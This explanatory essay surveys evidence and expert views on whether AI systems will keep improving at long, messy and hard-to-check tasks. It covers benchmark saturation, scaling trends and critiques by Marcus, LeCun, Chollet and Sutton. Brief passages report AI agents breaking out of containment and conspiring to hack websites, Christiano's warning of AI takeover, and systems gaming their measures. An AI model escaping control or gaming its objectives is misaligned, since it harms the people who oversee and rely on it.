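# Will AI systems keep improving at complex and uncertain tasks? Expert views and the evidence on capability trends

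## What makes a task complex or uncertain, and how AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can write working software, converse in many languages and solve research-level problems in mathematics. They do less well on work that is long, loosely defined or dependent on chance, and researchers disagree about whether the systems will keep improving at such work.

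The disagreement concerns two overlapping kinds of work. A complex task has many dependent steps, so early choices affect later ones and whoever does the work must notice and repair mistakes. An uncertain task involves missing information or an outcome that depends partly on chance, so a good decision can turn out badly. These definitions can still cause confusion because people call a task hard for at least four reasons: it is long, it is messy, its result is difficult to check, or its outcome is uncertain. A task can have any one of these properties without the others.

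### Four ways for a task to be hard

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI that works through long tasks, measures a task's length by the number of decisions or actions between the start and the finished result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the time a skilled person would need. Its tasks range from picking out a certain type of file (three seconds) to making a trading simulation run thirty times faster (eight hours). Small error rates add up over many steps. If each of 100 steps goes right 99% of the time and nobody can repair a mistake, the whole task succeeds only about 37% of the time. Task length is different from the amount of text involved, since finding one name in a novel is a short task with a long input.

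Messiness covers unclear goals, changing surroundings and other untidy features of ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measured it with 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the situation changes even if the system does nothing, whether an early mistake could do permanent damage, and whether part of the scoring is left unstated. Their test tasks averaged 3.2 points and none exceeded 8, whereas they estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate roughly 8% lower than the task's length alone would predict. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, but even the messier tasks were less messy than writing a research paper.

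Making a task messier for people does not always make it harder for a model. One METR task required finding a fact in a folder of reports. The researchers then made a messier version, in which the files had meaningless names and the question no longer named the report that held the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's model o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the report's name exactly as the question gave it, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed.

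How hard a result is to check is a separate matter. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, contrasts such puzzles with an essay, whose claims may take longer to verify than the essay took to write, and with a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test. A task is checkable if a machine can quickly mark its result right or wrong. In a judgement task, quality depends on expert opinion or becomes clear only much later.

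An easy way to check answers has a large practical effect, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) quantifies. If a system solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct is about 1 − e^(−pk). A system that succeeds one time in twenty therefore has a more than 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a hundred tries. A perfect checker would find that answer, but without one nobody would know which of the hundred to use.

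A task's outcome can be uncertain even when the task has none of the other difficulties. For example, a bet on a coin toss is short, tidy and easy to check, and skill doesn't affect the result. Skill does affect how most uncertain tasks turn out, but a single result is weak evidence of skill.

Fixing a bug that has tests is one of the most clearly defined kinds of real work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a widely used set of 500 such bugs from open-source software projects. The AI system receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and must produce a change to the code. A computer then runs two sets of tests that the system could not see. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other checks that the change broke nothing else, so it should pass both before and after. The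 work may take hours, but grading is quick and chance has little effect on the result.

Choosing a research direction may take only an afternoon, but it commits people to months of work, the options are open-ended, and usually nobody learns how the rejected option would have turned out. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried to test AI on this task. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) The model Claude Mythos proposed a better direction 64% of the time where Anthropic's researchers thought they had gone the wrong way, and 20% of the time where they thought they had chosen well. Neither figure is comparable to a success rate for bug fixes, because AI systems judged which direction was better, with the benefit of hindsight, and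 the first figure comes from cases that Anthropic picked because the human had erred.

Forecasting an election is a fairly short task with a very clear question, and people usually agree on the result within days of the vote. Yet if a forecaster gives the favourite a 70% chance and the favourite loses, the forecaster has not necessarily made a mistake, because outcomes correctly given a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Separating skill from luck requires a long record of forecasts.

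### How developers build and improve current systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development. In pretraining, a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights) processes vast quantities of text and learns to predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the weights slightly. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

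Post-training then adapts the model for use. Its most important form here is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as the known answer to a maths problem or tests for code. Developers call the version with automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

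How hard a task is to check affects how easily developers can train a system on it, as well as how easily they can measure the system's performance. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a rule of thumb, and Wei does not measure the proportion. Wei lists five conditions that make training easy: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Bug-fixing meets most of these conditions, and choosing a research direction meets almost none. Election forecasting falls in between, because the result is beyond dispute but arrives late and is weak evidence of how good any single forecast was.

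Developers can also raise performance by using more computation while a model answers. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, which lets it break a problem into parts and compare approaches. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, so it can act, see the result and act again. The software around the model, called a harness or scaffolding, stores notes, runs the tools and retries failed steps. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so a score on a long task reflects both the model and its harness.

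Scaling means improving performance by using more computing power, more data or larger models, with broadly the same methods. Larger training runs produced most of the gains of the past decade. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. A forecast based on one of these sources can be wrong while another continues to improve performance.

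### Benchmarks and why they wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It saturates when the best systems solve nearly all of it and their scores no longer separate them. Benchmarks now saturate quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts.

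Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. Its problems typically take a specialist mathematician several hours, and the hardest take several days. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026 and that its successor, Claude Fable 5, later scored 88%. Some of that rise may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, released a new version on 12 June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. On 1 September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* announced a further benchmark, made up of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August.

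In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how often the leading models' scores are too close to distinguish, using 60 language benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the typical gap that chance alone would produce. If that ratio is R, their index is e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. It can be high whether the leaders score around 40% or 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call this saturation only when scores are near the ceiling, and stagnation otherwise, but they concede that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to score higher on the index. Keeping test questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks did so, too few to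 settle the point.

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 bugs, caused much of the plateau in its scores. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for one bug required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so correct repairs that used any other name failed. About 82 of the 500 problems had such material flaws, which would limit an honest solver to a score of about 84%. Exposure to the problems during training, however, raised scores. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026.

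Even a faultless benchmark cannot show steady growth for long, because a percentage stops at 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score climbs. If α is 1 and ability starts three units below the benchmark's difficulty and grows by one unit a year, the yearly scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone who looked only at the percentages would see a surge followed by a slowdown, although ability grew at the same pace throughout.

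Ho and colleagues get around the problem by fitting a single scale to many benchmarks, using easy ones to separate weaker models and hard ones to separate stronger models. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they found that the best models had improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, which is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method does not use dates, so it does not assume this linear trend. Epoch AI applies the same approach to newer data in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

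The scale represents a model's ability with one number, which is only partly accurate. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test involving images. The scale also reflects only what its underlying benchmarks test, and Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years are quick to check. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, is not capped at 100% as a percentage score is, but it still needs tasks that someone can score. Pass-or-fail scoring also loses information on long tasks, because an agent that goes wrong at the second step gets the same result as one that goes wrong at the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results do not reliably predict usefulness in real work.

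### Three meanings of "keep improving"

The claim that AI will keep improving may mean only that next year's systems will score higher than this year's on most tests. A stronger claim is that scores will keep rising at the present rate, which makes sense only on a scale where a rate has a stable meaning, such as the ECI. The strongest claim is that AI systems will match experts at everything, including judgement tasks and work that no benchmark covers. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

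Evidence that AI systems will keep improving does not automatically show that they will improve at the present rate or become expert at everything. A long record of rising scores is a reason to expect further rises, but the present rate will last only if whatever drives it keeps growing or something else replaces it. Even a constant rate would not guarantee expert ability at everything, because scores could keep rising at that rate on bug-fixing while skill at choosing research directions improved more slowly. Progress could also slow down and still eventually reach expert level.

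According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most experts expect AI to continue to improve, but its scenarios for 2030, developed by the intergovernmental organisation OECD, range from stagnation to acceleration. Wiblin was also confident of further progress but unsure where it would lead. In July 2026 he thought it plausible that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, but he also saw "a very real chance" of a slower course lasting until the mid-2030s. He raised four doubts, all of which are compatible with scores continuing to rise. Nobody knows how wide a range of skills the automation of AI research requires, and current training methods may leave out some crucial abilities. It was also unclear how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks, and a shortage of chips could hold research back even after AI had taken over the researchers' work.

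## The case that performance will keep rising

Most people who expect AI to keep improving reason from its record rather than from a theory of intelligence. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Performance has risen with inputs that people can measure, above all the computing power used in training.
2. The gains come from several separate techniques, so one can slow down without stopping the others.
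3. The inputs are still growing.
4. AI has overtaken most past claims that it had met a permanent barrier.
5. Continued improvement is therefore the default expectation, and anyone who predicts a halt needs a specific reason.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions of imminent superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task) combine a view about the direction of AI progress with a view about its speed and scale. The five steps support only the view about direction, which is that performance will keep rising.

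### Measurable inputs and four drivers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that nobody really knew why larger models with more training data become more capable, and that the evidence was almost entirely empirical. That evidence is best for pretraining. Even Patel (2025), a doubter at the time, accepted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models had got better at predicting text along a clean curve as computing power grew by several factors of ten. But he knew of no comparable public trend for reinforcement learning. In a second interview, in February 2026, Amodei answered that Anthropic saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning, with scores on maths contests and many other tasks rising by a similar amount each time developers multiply the amount of training by a given factor.

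On a curve of this kind, steady progress depends on inputs that grow exponentially. In June 2025 Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that the computing power behind the leading systems had been growing more than fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. At twofold a year it takes about 40 months, so the same gain in performance takes twice as long.

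Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, predicted in March 2025 that four drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation while a model answers, and the agent software around it. Nineteen months later, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged that all four were still working. The arrival of reasoning models shows why having more than one driver matters, because developers had found a second way to turn computing power into performance while the first was still producing gains. According to Wiblin, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index was roughly constant from 2022 to 2024 and became two to three times faster once those models appeared in September 2024, although other ways of analysing the data show a smaller change.

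The four drivers are partly dependent on one another. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra was one of three researchers in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese-language account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge attributed the success of reinforcement learning partly to an earlier stage of training on large amounts of artificially generated reasoning, which already brings a model about 80% of the way to its final level. If that earlier stage stopped improving, reinforcement learning would have much less to build on. Having several drivers protects against the exhaustion of any one technique, but all four use the same chips and the same investors' money, so a shortage of either would slow them all at once.

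Todd expected the drivers to continue until 2028 and perhaps 2032, but he thought spending on computing power and research could not keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030. Patel gave the same limit in June 2025, citing chips, electricity and the share of the economy that training would absorb. On their account, the third step of the argument holds only for the next several years.

### Barriers that did not last

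Since 2022, people have kept predicting that AI progress was about to stall, and Wiblin observes that it never did. His main recent example is AI agents, which the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called "slop" in October 2025 and expected to need another decade. Guests on Patel's podcast were arguing that AI could not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, learned continually or received some other major change in design. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Karpathy had reversed his view. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on the supposedly necessary changes.

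His explanation is that more computing power and data made errors at each step rarer, until delegating a well-specified task took less time than doing it oneself. A small change in reliability can have this effect. If a task has 100 steps and errors can't be corrected, raising the success rate of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate of the whole task from 37% to 90%. Someone who tried a system before and after such a change might think it had made a sudden breakthrough, even though its reliability at each step had improved gradually.

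The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the same pattern over a longer period in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He thinks this has now happened, and he has lost patience with people who respond to each new achievement by naming another that would change their minds.

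Patel had defended a limited version of that response in December 2025. He wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It could not, and he concluded that such work involves more than he had realised. This is a fair reply to part of the argument. When a system passes a supposed barrier, anyone who said the method could never get that far was wrong, but someone who said only that the ability was necessary for a whole job may still be right, because the system may still be unable to do that job. The supposed barriers that AI has already passed are therefore good evidence that present methods will pass more of them, but weaker evidence about how many remain.

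### What Hassabis and Legg think is missing

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, expects human-level AI to require both further scaling and new ideas, and DeepMind is working on both. He said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the results. Coming up with the question or hypothesis is much harder, he said, and he thought present systems might still lack one or two ingredients.

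Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, described a more specific gap in a 2023 interview with Patel. Current models learn slowly during training and quickly within a session, but they lack something like human episodic memory, which lets a person retain a particular thing after experiencing it once. Legg saw fairly clear research paths towards fixing this and most other shortcomings, and no large obstacle. His optimism also rests on his view, held for over twenty years, that growth in computing power and data makes better learning algorithms more valuable, which draws more effort into finding them. Because this argument is about incentives, it gives more support to a general expectation of progress than to any date for a particular discovery.

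### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed position

Patel saw the gap that Legg thought researchers would close as the main reason to expect slow progress. In June 2025 he reported spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and draft essays with him for his podcast. He rated them five out of ten, but was more troubled that they did not improve with practice. His human editors had learned what interested him and his audience, while a model that picked up his preferences during a session lost them when the session ended. To get better results, users could only write better instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending that student away, and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

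In December Patel also pointed out that developers were paying for large numbers of practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this expense would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they were not, human-level AI was not close. He described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point. In his view, people are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for every small task in every laboratory.

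Optimists answered that AI would first automate AI research, and that the automated researchers would then work out how AI could learn on the job. Patel found this "super implausible" because human researchers had failed to solve the problem for most of a century, and the automated ones would lack learning abilities that children have.

By June 2026 Patel was giving the developers' plan more credit. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he set out their reasoning that practice on millions of checkable tasks might produce general problem-solving skill, and that a model with a long enough working memory might hold six months of experience in a job without any change to its weights. He doubted that checkable tasks were enough, because practice also requires tasks that can be repeated. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming problem in identical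 surroundings, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times. He also described a possible way for models to learn on the job, in which developers would take the version of a model that had been through a long session and train the original to make the same predictions, so that the lessons pass into its weights.

Five months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of what persuaded him was progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very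 little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel argued that this counted in his favor, because AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

He then argued that AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains better models. Much of the work is persistently trying combinations of known ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. Others had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to pass information across long texts, and a researcher friend of Patel's believes someone could have combined the pieces two years earlier. Patel also cited evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI that AI was already speeding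 up their research.

His opinion of current models as employees changed much less. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeated that missing learning abilities hold models back, and remarked that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. But he no longer believed that AI must learn as people do before it can automate AI research. He now imagined automated research producing as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, with on-the-job learning as one of the results.

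Two critics had told him something similar in June 2025, in replies to his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expected automated research to bring forward discoveries that had seemed likely to come in the 2030s. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the gap in learning was one of degree. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. He expected AI to automate AI research before it learned from experience as efficiently as the best humans.

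Patel's new argument is weakest in the step from AI research to everything else. Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can pursue without gaming it. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that methods built for narrow purposes have spread widely before, such as the transformer, which researchers designed for translation, and reasoning models, which they first developed on school mathematics and simple code.

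These examples make his claim plausible but do not show that an automated researcher could discover efficient learning, which nobody has yet observed. Patel's point about repeatability also applies here, since a company can run thousands of small training experiments but can afford very few at full size. Tadepalli (2026) also notes in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence of AI speeding up AI research cannot settle whether the resulting systems will master other fields, because skeptics expect data collection in those fields to cause the delay.

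### A steady trend or a speed-up

Patel now expects progress to accelerate, as do Kokotajlo and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano warns AI could take over within a year unless developers slow down.

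Others expect continued improvement without the explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gives only about a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. But by the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

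Nathan Lambert, who writes about the training of language models, takes another middle position in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects language models to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to run training across many chips. He thinks this would make experiments much easier and good research ideas more valuable, but would not make the models dramatically different in kind.

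Recent benchmark results do little to decide between these positions, because both imply high and rising scores for now. The difference will show if growth in computing power slows around 2030, as Todd and Patel think it must. If AI has taken over enough of the research by then, better methods could make up for the lost growth in computing power; otherwise, progress would slow. A steady trend lasting decades fits their reasoning least well, because research gains would have to offset the slowdown almost exactly.

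### From "has risen" to "will rise"

Extending a rising trend is reasonable only if the growth has a known cause, the cause is likely to persist over the forecast period, and the scale means the same thing at every level. AI meets these conditions fairly well for general performance over the next two or three years. The cause is known in outline, and companies have already committed much of the money needed to sustain it.

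Even careful forecasters have misjudged progress by measuring it in percentage points. Todd admits he did not at first appreciate that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%. On the S-shaped curve that relates ability to score, with a steepness of 1, the first rise requires a gain of 0.71 units of ability and the second 0.81. A rise from 10% to 12% requires only 0.20. If a system has just gone from 2% to 4%, a forecast of a steady two points a year will therefore be far too low.

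Errors in the growth rate also compound. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in exponential forecasts, small changes in how fast things accelerate can make a dramatic difference to when they happen. For example, if METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, as it did until mid-2024, it grows about elevenfold in two years, but if it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the slower rate to forecast that AI systems would complete tasks that take a person a full day by early 2027. According to Wiblin, the best systems were often completing software tasks of 12 to 24 hours by July 2026. The forecast was right that performance would rise but put the date too late, and the next change of pace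 could as easily be a slowdown.

Progress that looks smooth can also depend on separate inventions. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten and took part in the September panel, compared AI with Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Engineers sustained that growth through many distinct breakthroughs. In 张's account, O'Neill worries that AI may need a new basic design to become much more intelligent, and that present systems may be unable to help find one, in which case progress would stall.

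The other two panellists gave different answers when Patel asked why an explosion of superintelligence might not have happened by 2036. Millidge suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cross the gap between simulations and the real world. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then seems dull after some use. He thought poor judgement in research and engineering might make this cycle repeat more often than people expect.

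Only O'Neill's answer would falsify the prediction that performance will keep rising. Millidge and Schulman describe worlds in which scores keep rising but the work that matters most lags behind. The extrapolation is least secure for that work because its evidence comes mostly from tasks whose results can be checked, and a trend on one kind of work is a poor guide to another unless something connects the two. Mowshowitz notes that companies or governments could also end the trend deliberately by agreeing to limit the pace of development.

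### The financial interest of company leaders

Amodei, Hassabis and other company leaders have an obvious reason to predict rapid progress, because their companies need investors and customers to believe in it. The incentive was especially plain in November 2026, when Anthropic was offering its shares to the public for the first time (Zvi, 2026, *AI #195*). These leaders' unsupported predictions deserve less weight, especially when they rely on internal results that outsiders cannot see.

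How much to discount company leaders' forecasts depends partly on their record. Todd compared recent predictions with events and found that the leaders had been slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen. Most other groups had underestimated progress. Todd's comparison covers only about 18 months of unusually fast progress, so it does not show that the leaders would be as accurate in a slower period.

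Their conduct is also hard to explain by salesmanship alone. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build its successor, perhaps 60 days according to AdamYedidia (2026) in *Dwarkesh on public model release*. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI #197* that Anthropic has already taken some steps of its own to slow the pace. A sceptic can answer that warnings about a product's power also advertise it, and that rules may burden smaller rivals more. But people with a commercial interest may still be right, so their motives alone can't settle the matter.

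Bias can come from sources other than money. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies alarm, particularly among staff who watch thousands of agents at work every day. People can exaggerate sincerely, even if they own no company shares.

The better reply to the charge is that much of the case does not depend on the leaders' word. Anyone can inspect the published proofs, and outside groups run many of the benchmarks. Support from independent commentators is somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them revised their views in November 2026 because of a single METR report on Anthropic. The claims that depend most on the companies' word are about how much AI is speeding up their own research. These claims matter far more to the prediction of a speed-up than to the prediction that performance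 will keep rising.

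## The sceptical cases: limits of the method and the messiness of real work

Sceptics about AI progress make two different predictions. Some think language models lack something intelligence requires, so progress on the hardest work will stop until someone builds another kind of system. Others expect benchmark scores to keep rising but think ordinary work will change slowly, because much of it is messy, its results arrive late, and its practitioners know things nobody has written down. A year of record scores is hard to reconcile with the first prediction but consistent with the second.

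### Marcus on going beyond the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has long argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and become unreliable beyond it. For example, a network that has seen only worked examples of multiplication may learn an approximation of the rule and make more errors as the numbers get longer, whereas a pocket calculator applies the rule itself and is equally reliable at any of these lengths. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus reject the idea that scaling alone will fix such problems and favour systems that combine neural networks with software that follows explicit logical rules.

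On this view, AI should fail at planning, long exact procedures and unfamiliar problems. In April 2026, Marcus listed planning, reasoning and generalisation as persistent weaknesses in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, citing an Apple study of reasoning models and a Stanford catalogue of their errors.

Mathematics is now the best evidence against him. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Williams describes the proof as perhaps the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the answer can't have been in the training data.

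Marcus had already objected to conclusions of this kind. In a post on X earlier in the year, he complained that people assume success on highly verifiable mathematics carries over to everything else when there is "not a shred of evidence" that it does. Soham Mehta replied that OpenAI had overturned a long-standing conjecture in discrete geometry, but another mathematical success can't show that the skill extends beyond mathematics. Patel's example of reasoning models is a better reply, because they proved useful well beyond the mathematics and code they began with. This is some evidence that success in mathematics carries over to other work, but it doesn't show that it carries over to everything.

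Marcus also pointed out that outsiders don't know how many attempts failed. A proof is still valid if a thousand failed attempts came before it, but the number of failures matters in work where there is no way to tell which attempt is the good one.

Marcus favours hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with exact, rule-following software. An agent that runs its own code and submits its proofs to a checker is already such a system. Marcus can fairly count this as support for his approach, but it also means that developers could add the missing part to language models without replacing them.

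### LeCun on models of the world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind much image recognition, left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which builds "world models". A world model takes the present state of the world, s, and a possible action, a, and predicts the state that would follow:

s′ = f(s, a)

A system can plan by applying f repeatedly to imagined actions until it finds a sequence whose predicted outcome meets its goal, and then carrying it out. In a Paris talk excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said such systems would also need lasting memory, reasoning and the ability to make plans within plans. A plan to travel abroad, for example, contains a plan to reach the airport, which contains a plan to leave the house.

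LeCun thinks that learning to predict text does not give a model this kind of understanding. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that today's models are useful, but he answered "Absolutely no" when asked whether they would lead to human-level intelligence. At an event that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called the industry's bet that they will reach that level "complete BS".

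According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), LeCun said in the summer that language models are "completely useless" on real signals such as video or industrial sensor data. He thinks this is why nobody has built a domestic robot or a "level-five" car, which could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions.

Both gaps remained in 2026, although driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities. The cause is less certain than LeCun suggests, because expensive hardware and a shortage of training data also hold robots back. There is no equivalent of the internet for hand movements. Planning supports his argument less well, because agents now complete long software projects with many dependent steps. However, planning is unusually easy in software, because an agent can run the program and see what happens instead of predicting it.

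Some optimists answer that AI may not need physical skill to have enormous effects. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that people could have very little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. LeCun could be right about robots but wrong about how far AI can progress in research or office work.

He also has a financial interest in his prediction. Brown University reports that AMI Labs has raised over a billion dollars, and Gamble's interview describes it as a portfolio company of the investment firm Zetta.

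### Chollet on learning new skills

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks most tests measure the wrong thing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives his 2019 definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks", or how quickly a system learns something new. Suppose two systems play a game equally well, one after ten practice rounds and the other after ten million. They would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is far more intelligent. A developer can therefore raise a score by giving the system more practice without making it better at learning.

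His first benchmark consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each shows a few grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. Chollet expected larger pretrained models to do badly at this, and for several years they did. Scores rose once models began to adapt to each puzzle while working on it, for instance by writing out a chain of reasoning. The Decoder reported in 2025 that a specialised version of OpenAI's o3 had reached human level on the benchmark, and that Chollet saw a major shift in what AI could do.

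Chollet did not conclude that the problem was solved. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that passing the benchmark demonstrates "non-zero fluid intelligence" but shows little about how close a system is to human intelligence. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) argued that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) launched a third version of the benchmark, in which agents play unfamiliar games and must work out the rules themselves.

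AI systems of 2026 no longer fail at the task Chollet first chose, and his claim now rests on harder ones. This looks like what Aaronson calls a "neverending shell game". Chollet has a partial defence, because his definition of intelligence has not changed since 2019. He also named a stopping point in December 2024, saying that human-level AI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That condition is testable but very demanding, because a system could fail it through a few odd weaknesses and still do most jobs well.

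### Sutton on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language. But in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, he puts that ability at only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He and Javed, his former student, have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Their main complaint about current models is that the weights stop changing when training ends.

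They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis:

1. The world contains many other minds, so it is far more complex than any one mind.
2. Any system's knowledge must therefore be a rough approximation.
3. The best approximation depends on the part of the world the system is in.
4. A system that moves into a new part of the world must therefore keep learning.

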